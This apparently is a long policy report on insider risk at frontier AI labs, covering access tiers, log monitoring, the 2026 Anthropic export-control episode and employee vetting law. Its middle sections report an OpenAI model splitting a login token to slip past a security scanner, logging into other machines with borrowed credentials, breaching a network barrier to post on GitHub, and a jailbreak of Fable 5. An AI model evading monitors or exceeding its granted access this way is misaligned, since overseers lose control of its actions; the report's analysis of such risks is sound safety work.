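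Legitimate and harmful work often look the same, so a list of forbidden questions wouldn't be enough. A security engineer has to find a flaw before she can fix it, and a researcher who studies secret loyalties may need to create one. Forethought proposes allowing such work by default, logging it, and later comparing it with the person's official duties. It also suggests training models to refuse unless several people have approved the work. Some misuse becomes visible only across many sessions. For example, each of the questions about meeting rooms that Alfozan allegedly asked OpenAI's staff AI tool might have looked harmless.

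How much reviewers can learn from the logs depends on how they read them. If they read a random 2% of sessions, they have about a 45% chance of seeing at least one session from an employee who needs 30 to plan an attack, but only a 2% chance of seeing the session of an employee who asks a single question. Automated scanning can cover every session without producing more warnings than reviewers can handle. Anthropic's scan of its contractors' unfiltered chats flagged only about one in 110,000. But the contractors' exemption from filtering had also switched off some logging. Exempt users should be logged more, because the exemption removes another protection.

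The reviewers should work outside the user's chain of command, because a manager who reviews her own team's logs may have ordered the work they record. *AI Behind Closed Doors* proposes dividing this responsibility between a team that runs internal deployment and an independent board that oversees it.

Forethought wants more people to approve projects that use a lot of computing power, and reviewers to examine them more closely, because these projects are more likely to produce a secret loyalty that others can't detect. *AI Behind Closed Doors* similarly opposes large fine-tuning runs that nobody monitors. Staff routinely fine-tune models, which means training a finished model further. Forethought warns that any fine-tuning run could produce a model that ignores its original rules, so a limit based only on size would miss the risk from small runs. A lab could reduce that risk by testing every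 fine-tuned model for missing refusals, however small the run.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, is the most detailed public account of a company cutting off its own staff's access to a model. It concerns a general-purpose model that can work by itself for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, OpenAI found that the model kept trying to get around restrictions where earlier models had given up.

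In one case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. A security scanner detected a login token and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them as the program ran, so the scanner never encountered the whole token.

OpenAI paused internal access. It built new tests from these failures, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions. When the company replayed a small set of past cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and staff judged that those they missed were minor. OpenAI then restored limited access. It had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards when it published the account several weeks later.

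The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. That suits an honest employee whose model is misbehaving, but an employee who had asked for the forbidden work could dismiss the warning. In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how many staff regained access or what rule it used to choose them.

OpenAI imposed a second round of restrictions after the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's AI agents had carried out the attack, and OpenAI didn't find out until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). It stopped research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which jobs could resume.

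On August 7, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, its unreleased model. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company paused all internal Astra activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments and limits on network access. OpenAI also told Axios that it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. A significant number of jobs were still on hold on August 18. On September 1, *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, making it the first model to do so.

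OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new monitoring system in which simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

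This is a better defense against a dishonest employee than the July monitor, because the person who started the work no longer decides alone whether it continues. But the monitoring requirement for Astra covers its use with tools, so it might not apply to someone who types a question about a weapon and reads the answer. OpenAI's published restrictions also sort jobs by risk but don't specify which employees may run them.

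Other labs have published less. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to its own staff and a small number of outsiders. *Closing the AI Security Gap* praises Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for including an inventory of internal models, which a lab needs before it can decide who should use each model. The inventory groups models by name, so a version of Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards could appear under the same heading as the version on sale.

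OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program gives vetted security workers versions of its models that refuse fewer requests. A lab that checks outsiders before giving them a permissive model could reasonably also check employees who have access to more dangerous versions.

### The cost to alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. They rely on models that lack safeguards or have been deliberately made deceptive, which are the models a graded scheme would restrict most. If the scheme slows these researchers more than it slows the engineers who make models more capable, it could make the lab less safe.

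The delay depends heavily on how the lab grants exemptions. Suppose a researcher needs 20 experiments, each based on the last, and every approval takes half a working day. Approving each experiment separately would delay the project by up to 10 working days. A single pass for the whole project would delay it by only half a day, which is a strong reason to prefer passes for named projects.

OpenAI said its new controls caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." The company sensibly moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, although this implies that some of that work had been waiting too. Monitoring a job adds about 20% to the computing power it uses.

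A comment on *AI-enabled coups*, an Alignment Forum post about Forethought's report, suggests that instead of keeping unsafeguarded models, labs could train useful internal models with safeguards, remove the safeguards for a particular test, and delete the altered weights afterwards. This would work well for a test that lasts a week, but poorly for a researcher who studies the same model for months or has to repeat an experiment after a colleague questions the result. The lab could also still make another unsafeguarded copy, so it would need to control the retraining.

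*Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends that labs regularly survey their staff about how stricter security would affect their work. Researchers could point out approvals that waste time without making anything safer. They also know which shortcuts their colleagues will take if following a rule takes too long.

### Who checks a small circle

A lab can reduce the risk from ordinary employees by letting only a few trusted people use its best model, but those few would probably include its leaders. Forethought considers senior executives the most significant insider threat, because they may already have the permissions needed to misuse a model or be able to demand them. Requiring two approvals gives little protection against a chief executive who can dismiss both approvers.

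Forethought argues that no single team or small group of executives should have much more powerful AI research tools than everyone else. This applies to computing power as well as models, since a leader with the same model as his staff but 100 times as many chips could get far more out of it. Forethought says access should extend to employees on several teams, outside auditors and public evaluation bodies. If a capability is too dangerous to share that widely, it wants several independent parties to at least be able to monitor its use.

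A larger group of users is also more likely to notice that a model is misbehaving. If each user independently has a 1% chance per month of noticing and reporting a fault, 10 users have about a 10% chance of catching it that month, and 500 users have a 99% chance. Real users are less independent than this, because they tend to give a model similar tasks. OpenAI caught the long-horizon model's faults during limited use, which suggests that close monitoring can partly make up for a small group. But OpenAI did not know about the Hugging Face attack for a week, which shows how much depends on which activities the monitoring covers.

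The conflict eases if a lab separates permission to use a model from permission to read its logs. Thirty people might have access to a model without safeguards, while a board committee, an outside auditor and a security team could all see how those thirty use it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards, and top management can approve or reject its recommendations. A board committee oversees these decisions. The committee is therefore the main check if management is the problem, but it can act only on the information it receives.

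Some of Forethought's technical measures would make it harder for leaders to act in secret. Different teams would control different stages of training, and several people would review the code. The lab would also record a digital fingerprint of the weights as soon as training ended and keep it in several places. Checking the weights against that fingerprint would expose later tampering, but not a loyalty that someone had inserted during training. Forethought concedes that a determined leader could remove all these protections, though he would have more to explain if they were well established.

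Forethought also proposes that models alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. A memorandum from Apollo Research, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, lists whistleblowing by a model among the ways an AI system could leak secrets. Apollo means a model that reports information without the knowledge of the organization using it, whereas under Forethought's proposal the developer would set up the alerts in advance. But an alert about a leader is useful only if that leader can't block it, so a lab would have to accept some reporting that its management doesn't control. A false alarm could also send confidential research to outsiders.

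### AI agents with staff permissions

Labs increasingly give AI agents the kind of access employees have. An agent may read the company's code, run experiments and log in to other machines, often with the permissions of the person who started it. Vetting that person doesn't show how the agent will behave.

In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) compare human and AI insiders to see which lessons about human insiders also apply to AI. Paul Martin used to run the British government's center for protecting national infrastructure, and Sarah Mercer studies AI agents at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as someone who betrays trust by using legitimate access in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition still works with "entity" in place of "person."

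An organization can take protective measures both before and after it grants access. The usual checks on a job applicant have no direct equivalent for a model, only some rough counterparts.

| Check on a person | Nearest counterpart for an AI model |
|---|---|
| Education and work history | The developer's description of the model, and its test results |
| Criminal record | A public record of misconduct by models, which a body such as the UK AI Security Institute could keep |
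| Nationality | Where its developers designed and trained it |
| Associates, travel and debts | Its training data, and the values its developers trained into it |
| Psychological assessment | Personality tests, which have given patchy results so far |

A lab's own models all come from the same developer, so the row on nationality is of almost no use to the lab. Testing is the most useful counterpart, and testers can quickly put a model through thousands of situations, which they can't do with a job applicant. But OpenAI's existing tests missed the long-horizon model's faults, which appeared only in use.

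Martin and Mercer note that most known human insiders turned against their employers after joining. A model can also change after it passes its tests. New data may alter its behavior, well-meaning developers may gradually rewrite its instructions, or an attacker may secretly add others. An upgrade can introduce new faults, so a lab should test the new version as thoroughly as the old one.

Employees often keep old access rights when they change jobs, a problem known as privilege creep. Agents can accumulate permissions too. Martin and Mercer warn that an agent could get more access by hacking, impersonating someone, or persuading a manager that it can't do its work otherwise. After OpenAI added its new safeguards, the long-horizon model noticed that a computing resource was missing and used its owner's account to log in to other machines. It also tried to log in to other employees' machines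 without a good reason, but failed. OpenAI classed the incident as minor, though a security team would probably question a human employee who did the same.

The same model also disclosed a training method. OpenAI had told it to post the results of one experiment only on Slack, but the experiment's public instructions were to post them on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in the barrier that kept it off the internet, then published its work on GitHub. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but six later record-setting entries in the same public contest cited it.

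An employee may behave well because she fears prison or losing her career. Those punishments don't apply to an AI system, and Martin and Mercer point out that it's unclear whether anyone could hold one accountable in a meaningful way. A lab can, however, pause an AI agent, restore an earlier version and replay what it did, none of which is possible with a person. Apollo Research overlooks these practical differences when it calls the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by people.

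Apollo's memorandum deals with government agencies and their contractors. Many of their insider-threat rules refer to "a person" or "personnel" and so may not cover AI models. The memorandum recommends trying to provoke bad behavior in the setting where a model will work, then monitoring the model continuously and cutting off its access promptly when something goes wrong. The continuous monitoring resembles the government's move from periodic reinvestigation to continuous vetting.

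A two-person rule may fail if an agent asks to change training code and a copy of the same model approves it, because the copy probably has whatever flaw led to the request. Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check each other's work, which should make shared flaws less likely. But a lab may be reluctant to show its most valuable code to a competitor's model, so a human approver may be safer for sensitive changes.

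*AI Behind Closed Doors* treats AI systems as users with their own access rights. Under that approach, a lab could give each agent a separate account with fewer permissions than the agent's owner has, and have those permissions expire when the task ends. If an engineer started an agent to fix a website, the agent would be unable to retrain a model, even if the engineer could.

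## The June 2026 order against foreign access to Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic employees' access to two models by nationality, whereas most published schemes sort a lab's staff by what they do with a model. For two weeks, the company's foreign employees needed a government license to use Mythos 5, a model with unusual hacking capabilities. They also needed one for 18 days to use Fable 5, a version of the same model for the general public.

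Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer, so Anthropic offered it only to a small number of organizations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to point out flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

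At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He told the company to get a license before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. The requirement extended to foreign persons inside the United States. Lutnick also warned of criminal and civil penalties, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), a summary of press coverage.

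Anthropic confirmed in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the order covered its own employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. It dropped the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. For four days, a foreign engineer at Anthropic could legally use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, even though Fable 5 had more safeguards. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

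According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It had also promised the government early access to new models, quick warnings about ways around their safeguards, and more joint research. None of these commitments deals with vetting foreign employees. The government lifted its restriction on foreign access after Anthropic fixed the model's safeguards, which suggests that the company's staff had never been the government's main concern.

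### Where accounts of the letter differ

Anthropic described the order as covering "any foreign national," while Lutnick wrote "foreign person." US export law doesn't count permanent residents or protected refugees as foreign persons, although they are foreign nationals. A Canadian engineer with a green card would have needed a license under Anthropic's summary but not under Lutnick's wording.

News outlets disagreed about whether the order covered green-card holders. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* treated them as exempt, while Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, counted them as covered. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, attributes the words "foreign national" to Lutnick, but the passage it quotes matches Anthropic's statement. The text that Bloomberg obtained favors the narrower reading, which exempts green-card holders.

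Accounts also differ on what the order required. Anthropic called it a directive to suspend access. Lutnick's text required the company to apply for a license, so in principle the department could have approved some users or employees. But the White House had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to remove the models, so the company had no time to apply.

Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. A Reuters story published in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), reported that Lutnick feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Both accounts can be true, because Lutnick could name a general danger without explaining why these two models posed it.

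The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic could have avoided the order. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a minor problem. In its own tests, much weaker models could write the same exploit code as Fable 5.

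### The effect on Anthropic's staff

Managers gave employees several explanations for the order, according to NDTV's *US Order On AI Models Leaves Anthropic Workers Confused*, which relays New York Times reporting. Some staff first heard that foreign companies could gain access to the models, and others later heard that someone had found a serious vulnerability. "Does anyone know what to believe?" one employee wrote. Senior technical staff met with officials almost daily over the following days.

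Anthropic's two public statements don't say how many employees lost access or describe any research that stopped. Foreign staff could still use Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the older models, so those who mainly needed help with code may have lost little. A safety researcher studying Mythos 5 itself would have had no substitute.

Before June, administration officials had floated a much wider restriction that would bar foreign employees at US labs from frontier models, according to a report by The Information cited in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 article on the legal and policy site Just Security. Industry opposition kept the idea out of President Trump's June 2 executive order on AI. The letter to Anthropic revived the labs' fear of such a bar. That weekend, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying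 ahead depends on hiring the best people from anywhere.

### Deemed exports

The deemed-export rule allowed Lutnick to try to restrict people who were already in the United States. It treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's country. For example, if an engineer at a Texas chip company shows a controlled design to a colleague from India, the company has exported the design to India.

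The rule works for designs because a company can decide whether a drawing is controlled before anyone opens it, but a model's answers don't exist until someone asks for them. A foreign researcher might ask an internal model to fix a web page, then ask it how to make a part for a missile guidance system. The first answer wouldn't be controlled, but the second might be, and the lab might not find out until the researcher had read it.

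Just Security argues that some of a model's answers can count as controlled technology even when the model itself doesn't. This is most likely in tests of unreleased models, where staff check how much information about weapons or hacking a model can provide. A successful test may give the tester information that the law controls.

Lutnick avoided judging individual answers by controlling access to the whole model. This created other legal problems, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick didn't identify any such item. The Commerce Department also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet isn't an export if they don't transfer technology or source code. A bill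 in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which implies that it doesn't already have that power.

Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking capabilities gave officials some reason to worry about foreign military intelligence. But it says that requiring a license for every foreign person, regardless of country, is unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

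On June 18, four members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), two from each party, asked whether the department had followed a statute that they said required public notice and consultation between agencies. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to.

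Even a lab that knows every employee's immigration status could find such an order hard to follow. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that staff can use a controlled model indirectly, through an internal tool or an AI agent that passes on their requests. To shut out one foreign engineer, a lab would have to find every tool connected to the model and check who can use each one.

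### Technology control plans

Defense contractors, chip makers and universities have employed foreign staff under the deemed-export rule for decades. They use technology control plans, which are written procedures that set out who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

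Just Security recommends that frontier labs adopt these plans with one change. Other companies record who opened which file, but a lab would have to record users' prompts and its models' responses, because that is the only way to know whether someone received controlled information. The logs might also deter misuse, and they would help the lab report violations to the government.

The depth of screening would depend on the harm that an employee could do.

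| What the employee can do | Screening |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work, without the access below | Immigration status, and a check against government lists of restricted people |
| Query unreleased models, or test models for hacking or weapons skills | A review of foreign contacts, including travel and business ties |
| Move raw model weights or disable safeguards | The closest scrutiny, with a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and criteria adapted from SEAD-4 |

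Just Security expects most employees to need only the lightest screening. This may be too optimistic for a frontier lab, where engineers often use an unreleased model for everyday work and would all need a contacts review. The workload might still be manageable. If 1,600 people needed a review and each review took six hours, the work would occupy about five people full time for a year. State privacy law makes such reviews harder, but the government has offered to help labs with vetting.

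The plan wouldn't remove the need for licenses. Each application covers one employee and includes a résumé, which officials check for signs that the employee might pass technology abroad. The lab must keep the employee away from the controlled work while the application is pending. Exceptions let nationals of partner countries see some technology without a license, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals.

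The arms-export rules, known as ITAR, are stricter. They cover technical data about weapons, and officials have a policy of refusing licenses for Chinese nationals. A lab can't always predict which rules an answer will fall under, so Just Security suggests keeping these employees off some weapons-related tests. They could still use the model for other work.

### Nationality or conduct

The security argument for barring foreign nationals is that their governments can pressure them, especially if they have relatives in their home country. A bar works even if the lab never learns of the pressure, or if the pressure begins years after hiring.

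But the June order covered far more than the countries most likely to apply such pressure. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, calling the order "cartoonish." Ball couldn't understand why an administration that favored selling advanced AI chips to China would stop Britons from using American models.

A bar on foreign persons also misses many insiders. Ames, Hanssen, Snowden and Teixeira were all Americans. Alfozan, the Saudi engineer in the OpenAI recorder case, is a permanent resident, so Lutnick's wording wouldn't have covered him.

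Suppose 2,000 of a lab's 5,000 employees are foreign persons, and three of the 5,000 are malicious insiders. If foreign staff are no more likely than anyone else to be malicious, barring them would exclude 1.2 of the three on average. If they are five times as likely, it would exclude 2.3. That would greatly reduce the risk, but the lab would also exclude more than 800 honest people for each malicious insider.

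One ITAR provision offers an alternative based on conduct. It lets companies share certain technical data with foreign employees after screening them for "substantive contacts" with particular countries. These include regular travel, continuing contact with a country's agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. A Canadian with no such contacts should pass easily. If the lab also applied the test to citizens, an American with business partners in Moscow would deserve a closer look.

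In practice, the contacts test correlates with nationality. It would flag an engineer who calls her parents in Shenyang every week, though she could at least explain those calls. As with other vetting, a trained spy would hide the contacts that matter most. Contacts and conduct are still a better basis than nationality for most decisions.

### Foreign researchers and the risk of losing them

About 70% of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023, according to Center for Security and Emerging Technology figures that a Just Security article cites. The article also cites a finding by MacroPolo, which tracks AI talent, that 38% of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had earned their undergraduate degrees in China, up from 29% five years earlier. MacroPolo also found that 72% of China-educated AI researchers worked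 at US institutions, though the article doesn't explain which researchers this figure includes.

None of these figures shows how many lab employees a bar would exclude. The 70% includes immigrants who have become US citizens, and may include Americans who studied abroad. The conference figure includes authors who have never worked at a frontier lab. The labs don't publish figures for their own staff, but *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's employees are foreign nationals.

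Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the June order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers at American labs to return to China, which recruits AI researchers through programs such as Qiming. If he is right, a ban on foreign access could cause the kind of leak it is meant to prevent, because departing researchers would take their knowledge of training methods with them. But the order lasted only 18 days, so it is a poor test of his prediction. People rarely move their families to another country that quickly, and many may have expected the government to back down.

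Barring foreign staff could also weaken a lab's monitoring. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a warning that blunt restrictions can "push workarounds into less transparent channels." At a lab, a foreign engineer might ask an American teammate to run a prompt for her. The log would then show the teammate's name and be less useful to a reviewer looking for unusual behavior.

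### Since the controls ended

The withdrawal on June 30 applied only to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It left open whether the government can require a license for foreign staff to use the next model, at Anthropic or anywhere else.

Other labs had already begun to coordinate their releases with officials. On June 26 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad release in July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the president, argues that labs now need the government's permission in practice, although the June 2 executive order explicitly didn't authorize mandatory licensing. In early August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for frontier models but kept it secret, so foreign employees can't check whether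 it protects their access.

On August 3, five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) asked the administration to reply within 30 days on whether it would again use export controls against foreign nationals inside the country, and how it would avoid disrupting access for foreign employees "who are determined not to present a national security risk." Making that determination would require assessing employees individually, whereas Lutnick's letters had excluded and then readmitted Anthropic's foreign staff as a group.

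## What the law demands of background checks and what it forbids

A lab that assesses employees individually has to look into their lives. European rules now push the largest labs to make these assessments, while California, where most of them are headquartered, limits how they can investigate employees.

### The EU's insider-threat measures

The European Commission published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter (reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu) applies to the most advanced models. Labs that sign it agree to run "background checks on employees and contractors that have or might reasonably obtain" access to unreleased model weights, and on people who can reach the systems that control this access.

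The phrase "might reasonably obtain" covers many of the "sophisticated insiders" whom Anthropic's security standard leaves out. But the code only requires a lab to check these people. It says a lab must resist outside attackers with a team of about ten professionals and up to €1 million, but sets no comparable standard for insiders.

Signatories must also train staff to recognize and report insider threats, isolate models so that they can't copy themselves out, and check training data for tampering. At least every six months, they must review who is authorized to access the weights. The code counts senior managers and AI models as possible insiders, and it calls for "periodic personnel integrity testing" without explaining what that involves.

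The code doesn't explain what a background check involves either, so a lab that confirmed people's identities and searched criminal records might claim to comply. The stated aim is to stop people who seek a job in order to reach the weights, so a single check at hiring might be enough. Someone who only queries an unsafeguarded model, or who knows the lab's training methods, may need no check. A lab can also replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same aim, if it justifies the change to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules. The AI Office sees the full justification, but the public sees at most a summary.

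Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU code of practice. The European Commission lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign and that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

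Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act binds companies whether they sign or not. Fines can reach 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Security Management's *EU Commission Releases Security Requirements for Advanced General-Purpose AI Providers*. A lab with €20 billion in sales could face a fine of up to €600 million.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and sent its first formal questions to developers later that month. Some concerned protecting models against "physical, human and AI-related risks," according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission hasn't named the companies that received them. If the AI Office asks what a lab's background checks consist of, the answers could lead to a more precise standard than the code provides.

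American rules are less demanding. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company, but it doesn't require background checks. According to ClearanceJobs, a provision of the Intelligence Authorization Act would have the government write an "AI Security Playbook" covering insider threats, model weights and clearance decisions. Labs might adopt the playbook's advice, but it wouldn't oblige them to vet anyone.

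### An applicant in California

Suppose a woman who grew up in Chengdu and became a US permanent resident last year applies to a lab in San Francisco. The job is to maintain the servers that hold unreleased weights, so the EU code would call for a background check if the lab has signed it.

The lab can ask an applicant about her skills, her past jobs and whether she may legally work in the United States. California's Fair Chance Act generally prohibits it from asking about criminal convictions until it has made her a conditional offer.

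If the lab then hires an outside firm to investigate her, two laws apply. The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lab to tell her about the report in a separate document and get her written permission. California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, or ICRAA, covers reports on a person's character, reputation and way of life. According to Just Security, it also requires the lab to disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry and let her request a copy of the report.

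Suppose a background report shows that an applicant was convicted of breaking into a former employer's network. The lab has to consider how serious the offense was, how long ago it happened and how it relates to the job. A recent network break-in is an obvious concern in someone who would run the servers holding the model weights. The lab would find it hard to justify rejecting her over a ten-year-old shoplifting conviction. Before rejecting her, it must send her the report and give her at least five business days to respond. It generally can't use an arrest that didn't lead to a conviction, or a conviction that a court has sealed.

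Other parts of a clearance-style investigation run into separate rules.

| Subject | What the lab may do |
|---|---|
| Credit report | Obtain one, because the job involves valuable trade secrets |
| Past cannabis use | Not ask, unless the job requires a federal background investigation or clearance |
| Lie detector | Not request a test, with narrow exceptions that don't fit an ordinary applicant |
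| Social media | Read public posts, but not demand her passwords |
| Foreign contacts and income | Ask, preferably in the same way for every applicant for the job |

A lab in California therefore couldn't copy the government's clearance form unchanged, though the SL5 draft's "Private SF-86" might suggest doing so. It would have to remove at least the question about cannabis. It also couldn't order a credit report on a recruiter who has no access to money or secrets, although the draft would have her fill in the form. California's privacy law also requires the lab to tell applicants what personal information it collects and why.

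Banks have met similar obstacles. The *Insider Threat Best Practices Guide* (2025) from SIFMA, a securities industry trade association, cites "legal and practical barriers to performing employee background checks" among the reasons for its first revision since 2018. It also mentions restrictions on monitoring and profiling employees.

### Citizenship and national origin

The lab can't reject the applicant just because she isn't a US citizen. The Immigration and Nationality Act protects most permanent residents, refugees and asylees from citizenship discrimination in hiring, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires citizenship. If the job involved classified work under a federal contract, the lab could insist on someone eligible for a clearance. A belief that citizens are more trustworthy wouldn't justify rejecting her. Export rules wouldn't justify rejecting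 a permanent resident either, because they exempt permanent residents.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination based on national origin, which includes a person's birthplace and ancestry. It makes a national-security exception when a job is subject to a security program under a federal statute or executive order and the applicant hasn't met the program's requirements. A lab's own security program probably wouldn't qualify, because neither Congress nor the president has imposed it.

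The lab could ask every applicant about foreign income, business partners and contacts with officials, but asking only those with Chinese names would invite a discrimination claim. Even a uniform questionnaire will flag immigrants more often than people born in the United States, so the lab should be able to explain how each question relates to protecting the model weights. A second salary from a foreign military university is a strong reason for concern. Having parents in Chengdu is a much weaker one, and a court might decide that the lab was using it as a stand-in for the applicant's national origin.

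The government also has to separate foreign influence from ancestry when it grants clearances. A nominee's written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025) cite Executive Order 12968, under which the government doesn't discriminate by national origin when granting access to classified information. A lab can't consult intelligence files about a particular relative or contact, so it may be more tempted to rely on that person's country alone.

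### The complaint about disclosure

In *Written Testimony*, Tom Lyons (2026) asked the Senate Judiciary Committee to override state laws that he believes stop companies from checking employees for foreign influence. Lyons, a former CIA officer, co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies and universities resist economic espionage. He argued that a technology company can't tell whether a new employee draws a second salary from a program linked to the Chinese military. Taking the money may not be a crime, because the law usually applies only when someone takes a trade secret.

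Lyons singled out ICRAA, saying that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate." If a spy learns from her report that investigators have connected her to a front company, she can warn her handlers, who may work out how the investigators knew and give the next applicant they send a better cover story.

However, his claim that the law "prevents" these checks is overstated. A lab can investigate an applicant who consents, but ICRAA bars it from doing so secretly. His complaint is also weaker for existing staff, because both ICRAA and the federal credit reporting law relax their disclosure duties when an employer investigates suspected misconduct. It is strongest for applicants, whom the lab may have no reason to suspect.

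The disclosure duties exist because background reports contain mistakes, and the applicant is often the only person who can spot them. Suppose an investigator searches Chinese company records and finds that a man named Li Wei works for a weapons manufacturer. The applicant's brother is also called Li Wei, but he teaches chemistry at a school. If the applicant sees the report, she can correct it in a day. If she doesn't, the lab may reject her, and so may another lab that hires the same investigator. Consent matters too, since few people would want a stranger to question their neighbors about them in secret.

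Lyons proposed that Congress override ICRAA and give technology companies federal authority to check employees for foreign influence. He also wanted mandatory counterintelligence assessments for every federal contractor and grant recipient, which would cover any lab that sells to the government. A Just Security article proposes a narrower change that would lift only certain procedural duties for defined sensitive AI jobs.

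Even if Congress overrode the state law, the federal credit reporting law would still require an employer to give an applicant a copy of an outside firm's report before rejecting her because of it. The federal law's exception for national-security investigations is for government agencies. To allow secret rejections, Congress would also have to amend the federal law or have the government do the checking.

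In his testimony, Lyons proposes that Chinese researchers pressured by their government be able to report it and receive protection instead of prosecution. This might help more with coerced employees, because someone who expects to lose her job or go to prison has little reason to admit to such pressure.

### Government help under NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, opened a way for the government to help vet AI companies' staff. Section 4(c) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days, until October 3, 2026, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" sharing intelligence about threats, joint attack exercises and "assisting with personnel vetting."

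Vetting is therefore optional for both sides. The agencies could meet the deadline by sharing only threat intelligence, and a lab could accept that help without sharing its staff records. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's summary, also stresses that the arrangement is voluntary. Section 4(c) doesn't require the agencies to publish which companies have joined or what help they receive.

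The NSA's AI Security Center is responsible for building these partnerships, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. The center belongs to a part of the NSA that helps defense contractors strengthen their cyber defenses. The Pentagon could also bring in DCSA's background investigators. The memorandum does not specify whether "assisting" means advising a lab on its questionnaire, searching government files for an applicant's name or carrying out a full investigation.

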